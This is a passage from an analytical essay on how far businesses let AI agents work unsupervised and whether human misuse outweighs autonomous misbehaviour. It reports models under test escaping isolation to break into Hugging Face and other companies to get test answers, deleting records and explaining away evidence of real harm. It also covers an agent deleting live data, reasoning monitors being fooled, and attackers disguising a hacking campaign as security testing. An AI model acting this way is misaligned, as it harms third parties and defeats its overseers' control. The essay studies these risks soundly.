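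OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). In a September report under the same main title, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. If those were failures more often than the rest, the reported success rates were too high. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one human intervention.

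The agents look much weaker at the stricter standard of 80% success. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's agents reach it only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Published figures for Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon on METR's tasks range from about three to four hours. Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks are tidier and their lengths are based on how long newcomers take.

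OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. A team of ten making this trade would save four salaries and spend $14,400 a day on agents for the remaining six. At list prices, it would break even only if each researcher cost $3,600 a day, or about $900,000 a year. That figure is conceivable at a leading AI company but far too high for the employee who checks supplier statements. The survey answer is also a guess about the agents' value, and OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models.

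Anthropic has found that supervision becomes the limit as agents do more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and they responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work. The same employees wrote more code or closed more sales as they adopted new AI tools, but this isn't a controlled comparison, and people may adopt a tool because they have more work to do.

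OpenAI and Anthropic build the models they use, employ people who know those models well and have a commercial interest in reporting that the models work. Their results are better evidence of what agents can do under favourable conditions than of what an ordinary software department should expect.

### Customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, tried to automate much of its customer service and later partly reversed the change. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time employees, cut the average time to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to under two, and would add $40 million to that year's profit.

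In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept its AI assistant. That November it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 employees and had saved $60 million.

Klarna moved to a mixed arrangement in which AI handles most chats and people handle those where the customer wants a person. It did not abandon automation, as some people concluded in 2025 that it had. All the figures are the company's own, and the comparison of two minutes with 11 is unfair if people were left with the harder cases. Klarna also reported a 25% fall in repeat enquiries, but this is a doubtful measure of quality because customers who give up in frustration also stop writing.

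*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) compared customer-support workers who had an AI assistant with colleagues who were still waiting for it. The study covered 5,172 workers at a company that introduced the assistant to different groups at different times. The assistant only suggested replies, and workers decided whether to use them. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the best workers gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

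The two cases help to explain why firms find autonomy tempting. If a chat costs $5 in wages, resolving 15% more chats per hour saves about 65 cents per chat. An agent that handles two-thirds of chats alone saves an average of $3.33 in wages per chat, or about $2.73 after paying a supplier 60 cents for every chat. The firm would therefore save more with the agent unless poorer service cost it more than about $3.10 for each chat the agent handled. Losing a customer can easily cost far more than that. But the wage savings appear in the next month's accounts, while the firm may take a year to notice that customers are leaving.

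### Freelance projects

Companies choose which results to publish, so an independent test on paid work is useful. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on projects that freelancers had already completed. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633.

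The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent reached 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The index has only 240 projects, so the 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from about 12% to 21%. Part of the rise came from larger budgets and better software around the models. The leaderboard doesn't yet include later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

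Evaluators allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If a client tried it on every project and hired a freelancer after each failure, a 15.8% success rate would save an average of about $100 in freelancer fees per project, on projects averaging $633. That is less than the $150 an attempt could cost. The agent would have to succeed about 24% of the time to cover that maximum, excluding the cost of review. Many attempts probably cost less, and a client could also try the agent only on work it does well. In the early tests, successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

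Checking the work was difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older AI models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%, so at least about two-thirds of the work the judge approved would have been unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. A reviewer has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at its shape to notice this, which today's agents do poorly.

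The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the human completion time increased, whereas METR's time horizons are based on success falling as tasks get longer. An agent may finish in minutes a digital art or programming project that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music. Employers therefore can't choose which projects to delegate by length alone.

Higher scores wouldn't mean that agents could replace freelancers entirely. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks in this kind of benchmark are well defined and largely self-contained. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client, which freelancers often have to do to find out what the client wants before starting.

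### Which tasks suit autonomy

The amount of freedom that organisations give their agents depends heavily on how they can check the work and what a mistake would do:

| Work | How people check it | Effect of a mistake | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining infrastructure in a sealed-off test environment | Automatic tests | None outside the test environment | The agent explores freely |
| Investigating software faults | An engineer reads the report | Wastes the engineer's time | The agent investigates and an engineer makes changes |
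| Getting insurers' approval for treatment | Experts check doubtful cases and a sample | May delay a patient's treatment | The agent follows a fixed sequence |
| Answering Klarna's customers | Complaints and repeat enquiries | May misinform or lose a customer | The agent answers and a person is available |

When its work is easy to check, an agent can try things and discard what fails. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, only the one in the first row let its agent explore without constraints, and automatic tests checked the agent's changes before they reached the live system. An insurance team may not learn that its agent was wrong until a payment fails or an approval arrives late. Open-ended research is even harder to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two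 unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. AI reviewers had found many of the problems beforehand, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

Reversible work also suits autonomy, because a company can undo an agent's mistakes. OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring a training run, which mostly involves reading and so leaves little to undo. But they might have done well because monitoring is easier, not because it is reversible. Similarly, programming is easy to test and to reverse, and there is a huge amount of training data for it. We can't tell from the available cases how much each of these factors matters.

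Tolerance of delay makes an agent easier to deploy, but it doesn't strengthen the case for removing the human reviewer. Two-thirds of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams could let their agents work in the background, some of them overnight. The extra time lets an agent check its work or try again, but it also lets a person approve the result.

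Robotaxis are an exception to this pattern, because a crash can't be undone and a car can't wait for approval before braking. Their operators instead spent years building a safety record before they expanded, and few office agents have such a record.

An organisation can also change a task to suit an agent. The online shop could hold its agent's small refunds overnight. Each morning, an employee could check a sample, along with any refund that looked unusual, and cancel the bad ones before the shop lost any money. Customers would wait a day longer for their refunds, but most would barely notice.

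## Whether human misuse matters more than autonomous misbehaviour

Most organisations restrict or supervise their agents, and some people see this as a reason to worry less about the agents and more about the people who use AI. The argument has three steps:

1. If organisations mostly use narrow tools and supervised agents, few agents have room to do serious damage by themselves.
2. People who want to steal, spy or deceive already exist, and they can use any kind of AI system.
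3. Most of the harm from AI will therefore come from misuse rather than autonomous misbehaviour.

A government that accepted that human misuse matters more than autonomous misbehaviour would spend more on policing and network security than on research into controlling agents. A business would worry more about who can use its AI than about what the AI might do unprompted.

### Versions of the argument

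In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI, mainly because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be worth using. Businesses try a system on minor work before they trust it with anything important. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it a more important job.

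Their version doesn't require a person to approve every action. They think such a rule would remove most of the benefit of automation, so reviewers would start approving everything or the firm would lose to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access and automatic cut-offs. Widespread use of autonomous agents therefore wouldn't refute them, as long as businesses controlled the agents in these ways.

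They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against people's intentions on a disastrous scale, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the earth, until further measurements resolved the question.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI for their own ends than about autonomous misbehaviour. Their concerns include terrorism and cyberwar, but they think the most common problem will be business practices that increase inequality. An employer who uses AI to hold down wages may not intend any harm, so much of what concerns them isn't misuse in the sense used here. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

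In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, without ranking them. They found well-documented cases of criminals using AI for scams, blackmail and cyberattacks, but little systematic data on how common or damaging these are. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control altogether. These findings support worrying about misuse first, but the report covers only evidence published before December 2025, and the most important cases of autonomous misbehaviour came to light in 2026.

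### Harm from incentives

AI can also cause harm when nobody intends it and the system works as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that sorting risks into misuse and accidents focuses too much on the person or system that acted last. They add a third category, structural risk, for harm that arises from the incentives and competition around a technology.

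One example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Other engineers under the same pressure might well have made the same choice.

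Ash and Birch, the imaginary bookkeeping firms, are a similar case. Neither wants to hurt suppliers, but competition leads both to drop review. Policing criminals wouldn't prevent the suppliers' losses.

Negligence is also hard to classify. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs. misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader interprets the post to mean that much of the danger comes from negligence, which falls between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, replies that the word "accident" doesn't excuse anyone, since people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. If a manager knowingly runs an unreliable agent without review to save money, the manager doesn't intend the agent's errors but has chosen to risk them. Whether people cause most AI harm can depend on how such cases are classified.

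### When the person approving is the attacker

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

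Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it and deciding which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

This was a human-in-the-loop system, but the humans supervising it were the attackers. Claude sometimes reported stolen login details that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Careful review made the espionage campaign more effective by catching these mistakes, just as it helps a shop catch its refund agent's mistakes.

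Approval can stop misuse when someone other than the wrongdoer gives it. If a customer tricks a shop's agent into proposing a $1,000 refund, an employee can reject it. If the employee is the thief, the shop needs a second person to approve large payments. Even an honest reviewer may miss a bad request. In Anthropic's coding study, testers let through most of the dangerous commands.

Choosing a narrow tool doesn't prevent misuse either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The espionage group exploited the same problem by splitting its attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, and by telling Claude that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences.

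### Cheaper labour for crime

Besides giving criminals better tools, agents do work that they would otherwise do themselves or pay others to do. If people do only 10–20% of the work in an attack, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets.

Cheaper labour also makes more crimes profitable. Suppose a fraud takes five hours of skilled work per target, the fraudster values that time at $30 an hour, and the average takings are $60. The work costs $150, so the fraud isn't worth committing. If an agent does 85% of the work for $10, the total cost falls to $32.50 and the fraud earns an average profit of $27.50 per target.

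A fraudster also has less reason than a shop to supervise the agent. Review is worth paying for only when mistakes are expensive, and a fraudster whose agent bungles one approach may lose only a few cents before moving on to the next target. A spy agency that wants to stay hidden has more to lose from a mistake, which may be one reason the espionage group kept its approval steps.

Later cases suggest that this way of working has spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One suspected Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI agents to rewrite its malware whenever a security product detected it. In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a theft and extortion group, broke into a software supplier and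 took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

Anthropic concludes that individuals can now sustain campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It chose the cases behind this conclusion because they were notable, so they aren't typical. Criminals also stole and sold data long before they had AI. Only the harm they couldn't have done without AI is due to it, and nobody has measured that harm.

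In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. This supports the view that misuse will come first, since a hospital may spend a year approving an agent that a criminal can start using in an afternoon. But it also means some of the least careful users will be among the first to run agents without supervision. A criminal's agent can misbehave too, for example by destroying records that its user only meant to copy.

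An agent that can work for hours without help saves wages for honest businesses and criminals alike, so the risks of human misuse and autonomous misbehaviour are likely to grow together. It would be inconsistent to expect cheap, capable agents to cause a wave of crime without also expecting businesses to use them.

More attacks need not cause more damage if defences improve as quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan note that for years programs have found software flaws far faster than people can, and that this helped defenders because they could search their own systems more deeply than outsiders could. They don't expect a smooth transition, though. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies often have weak defences and nobody to run such searches.

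### Agents that broke into real companies

In 2026, agents also broke into companies when nobody wanted them to. The best-known case began in July, during what OpenAI (2026) describes as routine testing. The company was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they did this to get the answers to the test.

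OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and adds that the models communicated through unauthorised channels. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

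OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins, and the company later found a fourth. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

| Model | What it did | Known damage or outcome |
|---|---|---|
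| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no worse than the other cases |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target | Took login details, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public library of Python software | 15 outside systems ran it, and the model used login details from one to enter a security company's database |
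| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The company also hadn't told them which systems were off limits. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated.

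After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) changed its view and now says that the models showed biased reasoning, explaining away evidence that would have required them to stop, and pursued their tasks recklessly. Investigators re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, giving it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

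The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most re-runs. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real company.

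Other developers and testers had similar incidents. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's models had done the same. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

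### What the break-ins do to the argument

The incidents are less alarming for ordinary businesses than they sound, because the developers had asked the models to hack something, which a business would not ask of an agent that handles refunds. The developers had also turned off safeguards that customers normally get. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

But they do weaken the claim that narrow tools and supervision leave few agents free to misbehave. Developers have to test what their most capable agents can do, whatever their customers buy, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face would still have existed if every business used only narrow tools.

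They also expose a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system must do well on minor work before anyone gives it access to something important. OpenAI's models got that access by breaking out during the test, and Anthropic's models got it because somebody had set up the test incorrectly.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the developers caught the problem, stopped the tests and improved their models, much as the robot's owner would. That reply is fair for the damage done so far, but it depends on someone noticing quickly, and Anthropic didn't discover the January break-in by Opus 4.6 until August.

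Opus 4.7 assumed that it was allowed to attack a company because it could reach it. A refund agent in an office could make the same mistake and change a customer's account because it had the password. Agents have also misbehaved outside hacking tests. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier called the practice unethical, and a Replit agent deleted live data.

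So far, known misuse has done much more damage than autonomous misbehaviour. Hugging Face lost some internal data and four code repositories. In one theft linked to ShinyHunters, criminals took millions of payment-card records from a single technology provider. Anyone who looks only at documented harm has good reason to put misuse first.

### Why the known cases are a poor count

Anthropic (2026) analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Developers have disclosed only a handful of break-ins by their own misbehaving agents. The difference is partly due to how hard companies look for each kind of incident.

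AI suppliers regularly search for customers who break their rules, but Anthropic searched its records for this kind of break-in only after OpenAI's disclosure. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs and found six that had led to break-ins, or one in 23,500. That search missed the records containing the January incident. A second search, of about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious. Neither of the two victim companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

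Few businesses could search their agents' records so thoroughly. If investigators found 40% of misuse cases but only 5% of misbehaviour cases, 100 known cases of misuse and 10 of misbehaviour would mean 250 and 200 actual cases. These percentages are invented, but they show how a tenfold difference in known cases could come from similar numbers of actual ones.

Misuse can go uncounted too. Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, while criminals can run freely available models on their own computers. The victim of a convincing scam may never learn that an AI wrote the messages. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it reflects what journalists find interesting. Nobody knows whether the records understate misuse or autonomous misbehaviour more.

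Investigators can also confuse human misuse with autonomous misbehaviour. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, said that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, but that the company didn't know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source. If it hadn't, many people would probably have counted the break-in as a crime by an unknown hacker.

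New laws may not fill these gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would require developers to report a short list of severe events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage. It would exempt anything that happened during structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Developers could therefore choose not to report incidents like the 2026 break-ins, even if the damage were far greater.

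### Frequent harm and rare disasters

Even a perfect count of past cases might not show which risk is greater. Suppose misuse causes 10,000 incidents a year and misbehaviour causes 200, with an average loss of $50,000 in both cases. Misuse then costs $500 million a year and misbehaviour $10 million. The ranking can change if either could also cause a $1 trillion catastrophe:

| Chance of a catastrophe each year | Expected yearly loss from misuse | Expected yearly loss from misbehaviour |
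|---|---|---|
| None from either | $500 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 from misbehaviour only | $500 million | $110 million |
| 1 in 1,000 from misbehaviour only | $500 million | $1,010 million |
| 1 in 1,000 from each | $1,500 million | $1,010 million |

If only misbehaviour can cause a catastrophe, it becomes a greater risk than misuse once the yearly chance of catastrophe is above about one in 2,000. We can't easily learn from experience whether the chance is that high, because a decade without a catastrophe is almost as likely if the yearly risk is one in 1,000 (99.0%) as if it is one in 10,000 (99.9%).

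Misuse could also cause a catastrophe, which is a good reason to take it seriously even if its everyday cost turns out to be modest. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A person who wants to cause a disaster will look for the most damaging plan available, whereas an agent that goes wrong by accident usually isn't trying to do damage.

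Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, is more worried about misbehaviour than about misuse. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He is concerned that developers train models to get high scores instead of helping people, and that the models are learning to cheat the scoring. If he is right, misbehaviour is the greater danger, even if humans are behind nearly every AI crime before a takeover. A business couldn't protect itself by buying narrow tools, because a takeover could begin with a developer's own agents.

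The Hugging Face break-in fits part of this concern, since the models went after the answers instead of solving the test. It is much weaker evidence that models will seize power. In its four cases, Anthropic found no sign that a model had goals beyond its assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide its actions. OpenAI's models used unauthorised channels to communicate, so its case is less reassuring about models working together.

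Narayanan and Kapoor reject forecasts of this kind as a basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but there are no earlier AI takeovers to count, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection to treating Christiano's forecast as a measurement, but it applies equally to confidence that the chance is below one in 2,000. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to labelling a risk "speculative" and then giving it low priority. Similarly, astronomers kept measuring the asteroid because they didn't know whether it would hit.

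### Measures that address one risk or both

Ranking the two risks matters less for measures that reduce both. Many measures do, because criminals and misbehaving agents often need to exploit the same weaknesses in a victim's defences.

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing security flaws and limiting access | Gives criminals fewer ways in | Gives agents fewer ways in |
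| Automatically blocking dangerous actions | Stops some attacks, unless the criminal uses a model without the block | Stops some harmful actions, if nobody has turned the block off |
| Training agents to respect limits | Makes some criminal requests fail, but attackers can disguise them | Makes agents less likely to exceed their instructions |
| Approval by the user | Doesn't help if the user means harm | Catches some mistakes |
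| Isolating tests from the internet | No effect on criminals | Makes it harder for agents under test to reach real systems |
| Checking customers and banning accounts | Removes known criminals from a supplier's service | Little effect |
| Restricting who can obtain a model | May delay criminals | Doesn't stop misbehaviour by the developer's own agents |

Narayanan and Kapoor favour the defences in the first row. They argue that email filters do more against fraud than trying to stop models from writing persuasive emails, and that stronger networks would also limit the damage from a misaligned AI. Anthropic's models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, to get into the companies they attacked, so ordinary security might have kept them out. It would have been less reliable against OpenAI's models, which escaped through a previously unknown flaw.

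Anthropic found that the filters it built to stop customers from misusing Claude Fable 5 for hacking would have blocked all three break-ins it studied in depth. It had left such filters off to measure what the models could do. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 case because, based on that reasoning, it classified the environment as simulated.

The two camps disagree most sharply over restricting who can obtain a model. Someone who mainly fears an AI takeover might favour limiting powerful AI to a few companies, because a government could then watch those companies closely. Kapoor and Narayanan expect freely available models to catch up within months, so they think restrictions would delay misuse only briefly. They also warn that relying on a few suppliers would leave many businesses exposed to the same fault. Two of the models responsible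 for the 2026 break-ins were internal research models that no customer could obtain, so restricting customers' access would not have stopped them.

For the online shop, the cheapest precautions work against both risks. If its refund agent can pay only the price of the order, and only to the card the customer used, neither a thief who takes control of the agent nor an agent that goes wrong by itself can steal much. Paying an employee to approve each refund adds protection against dishonest customers and the agent's mistakes, but the shop would need someone else to audit the approvals in case the employee is dishonest.
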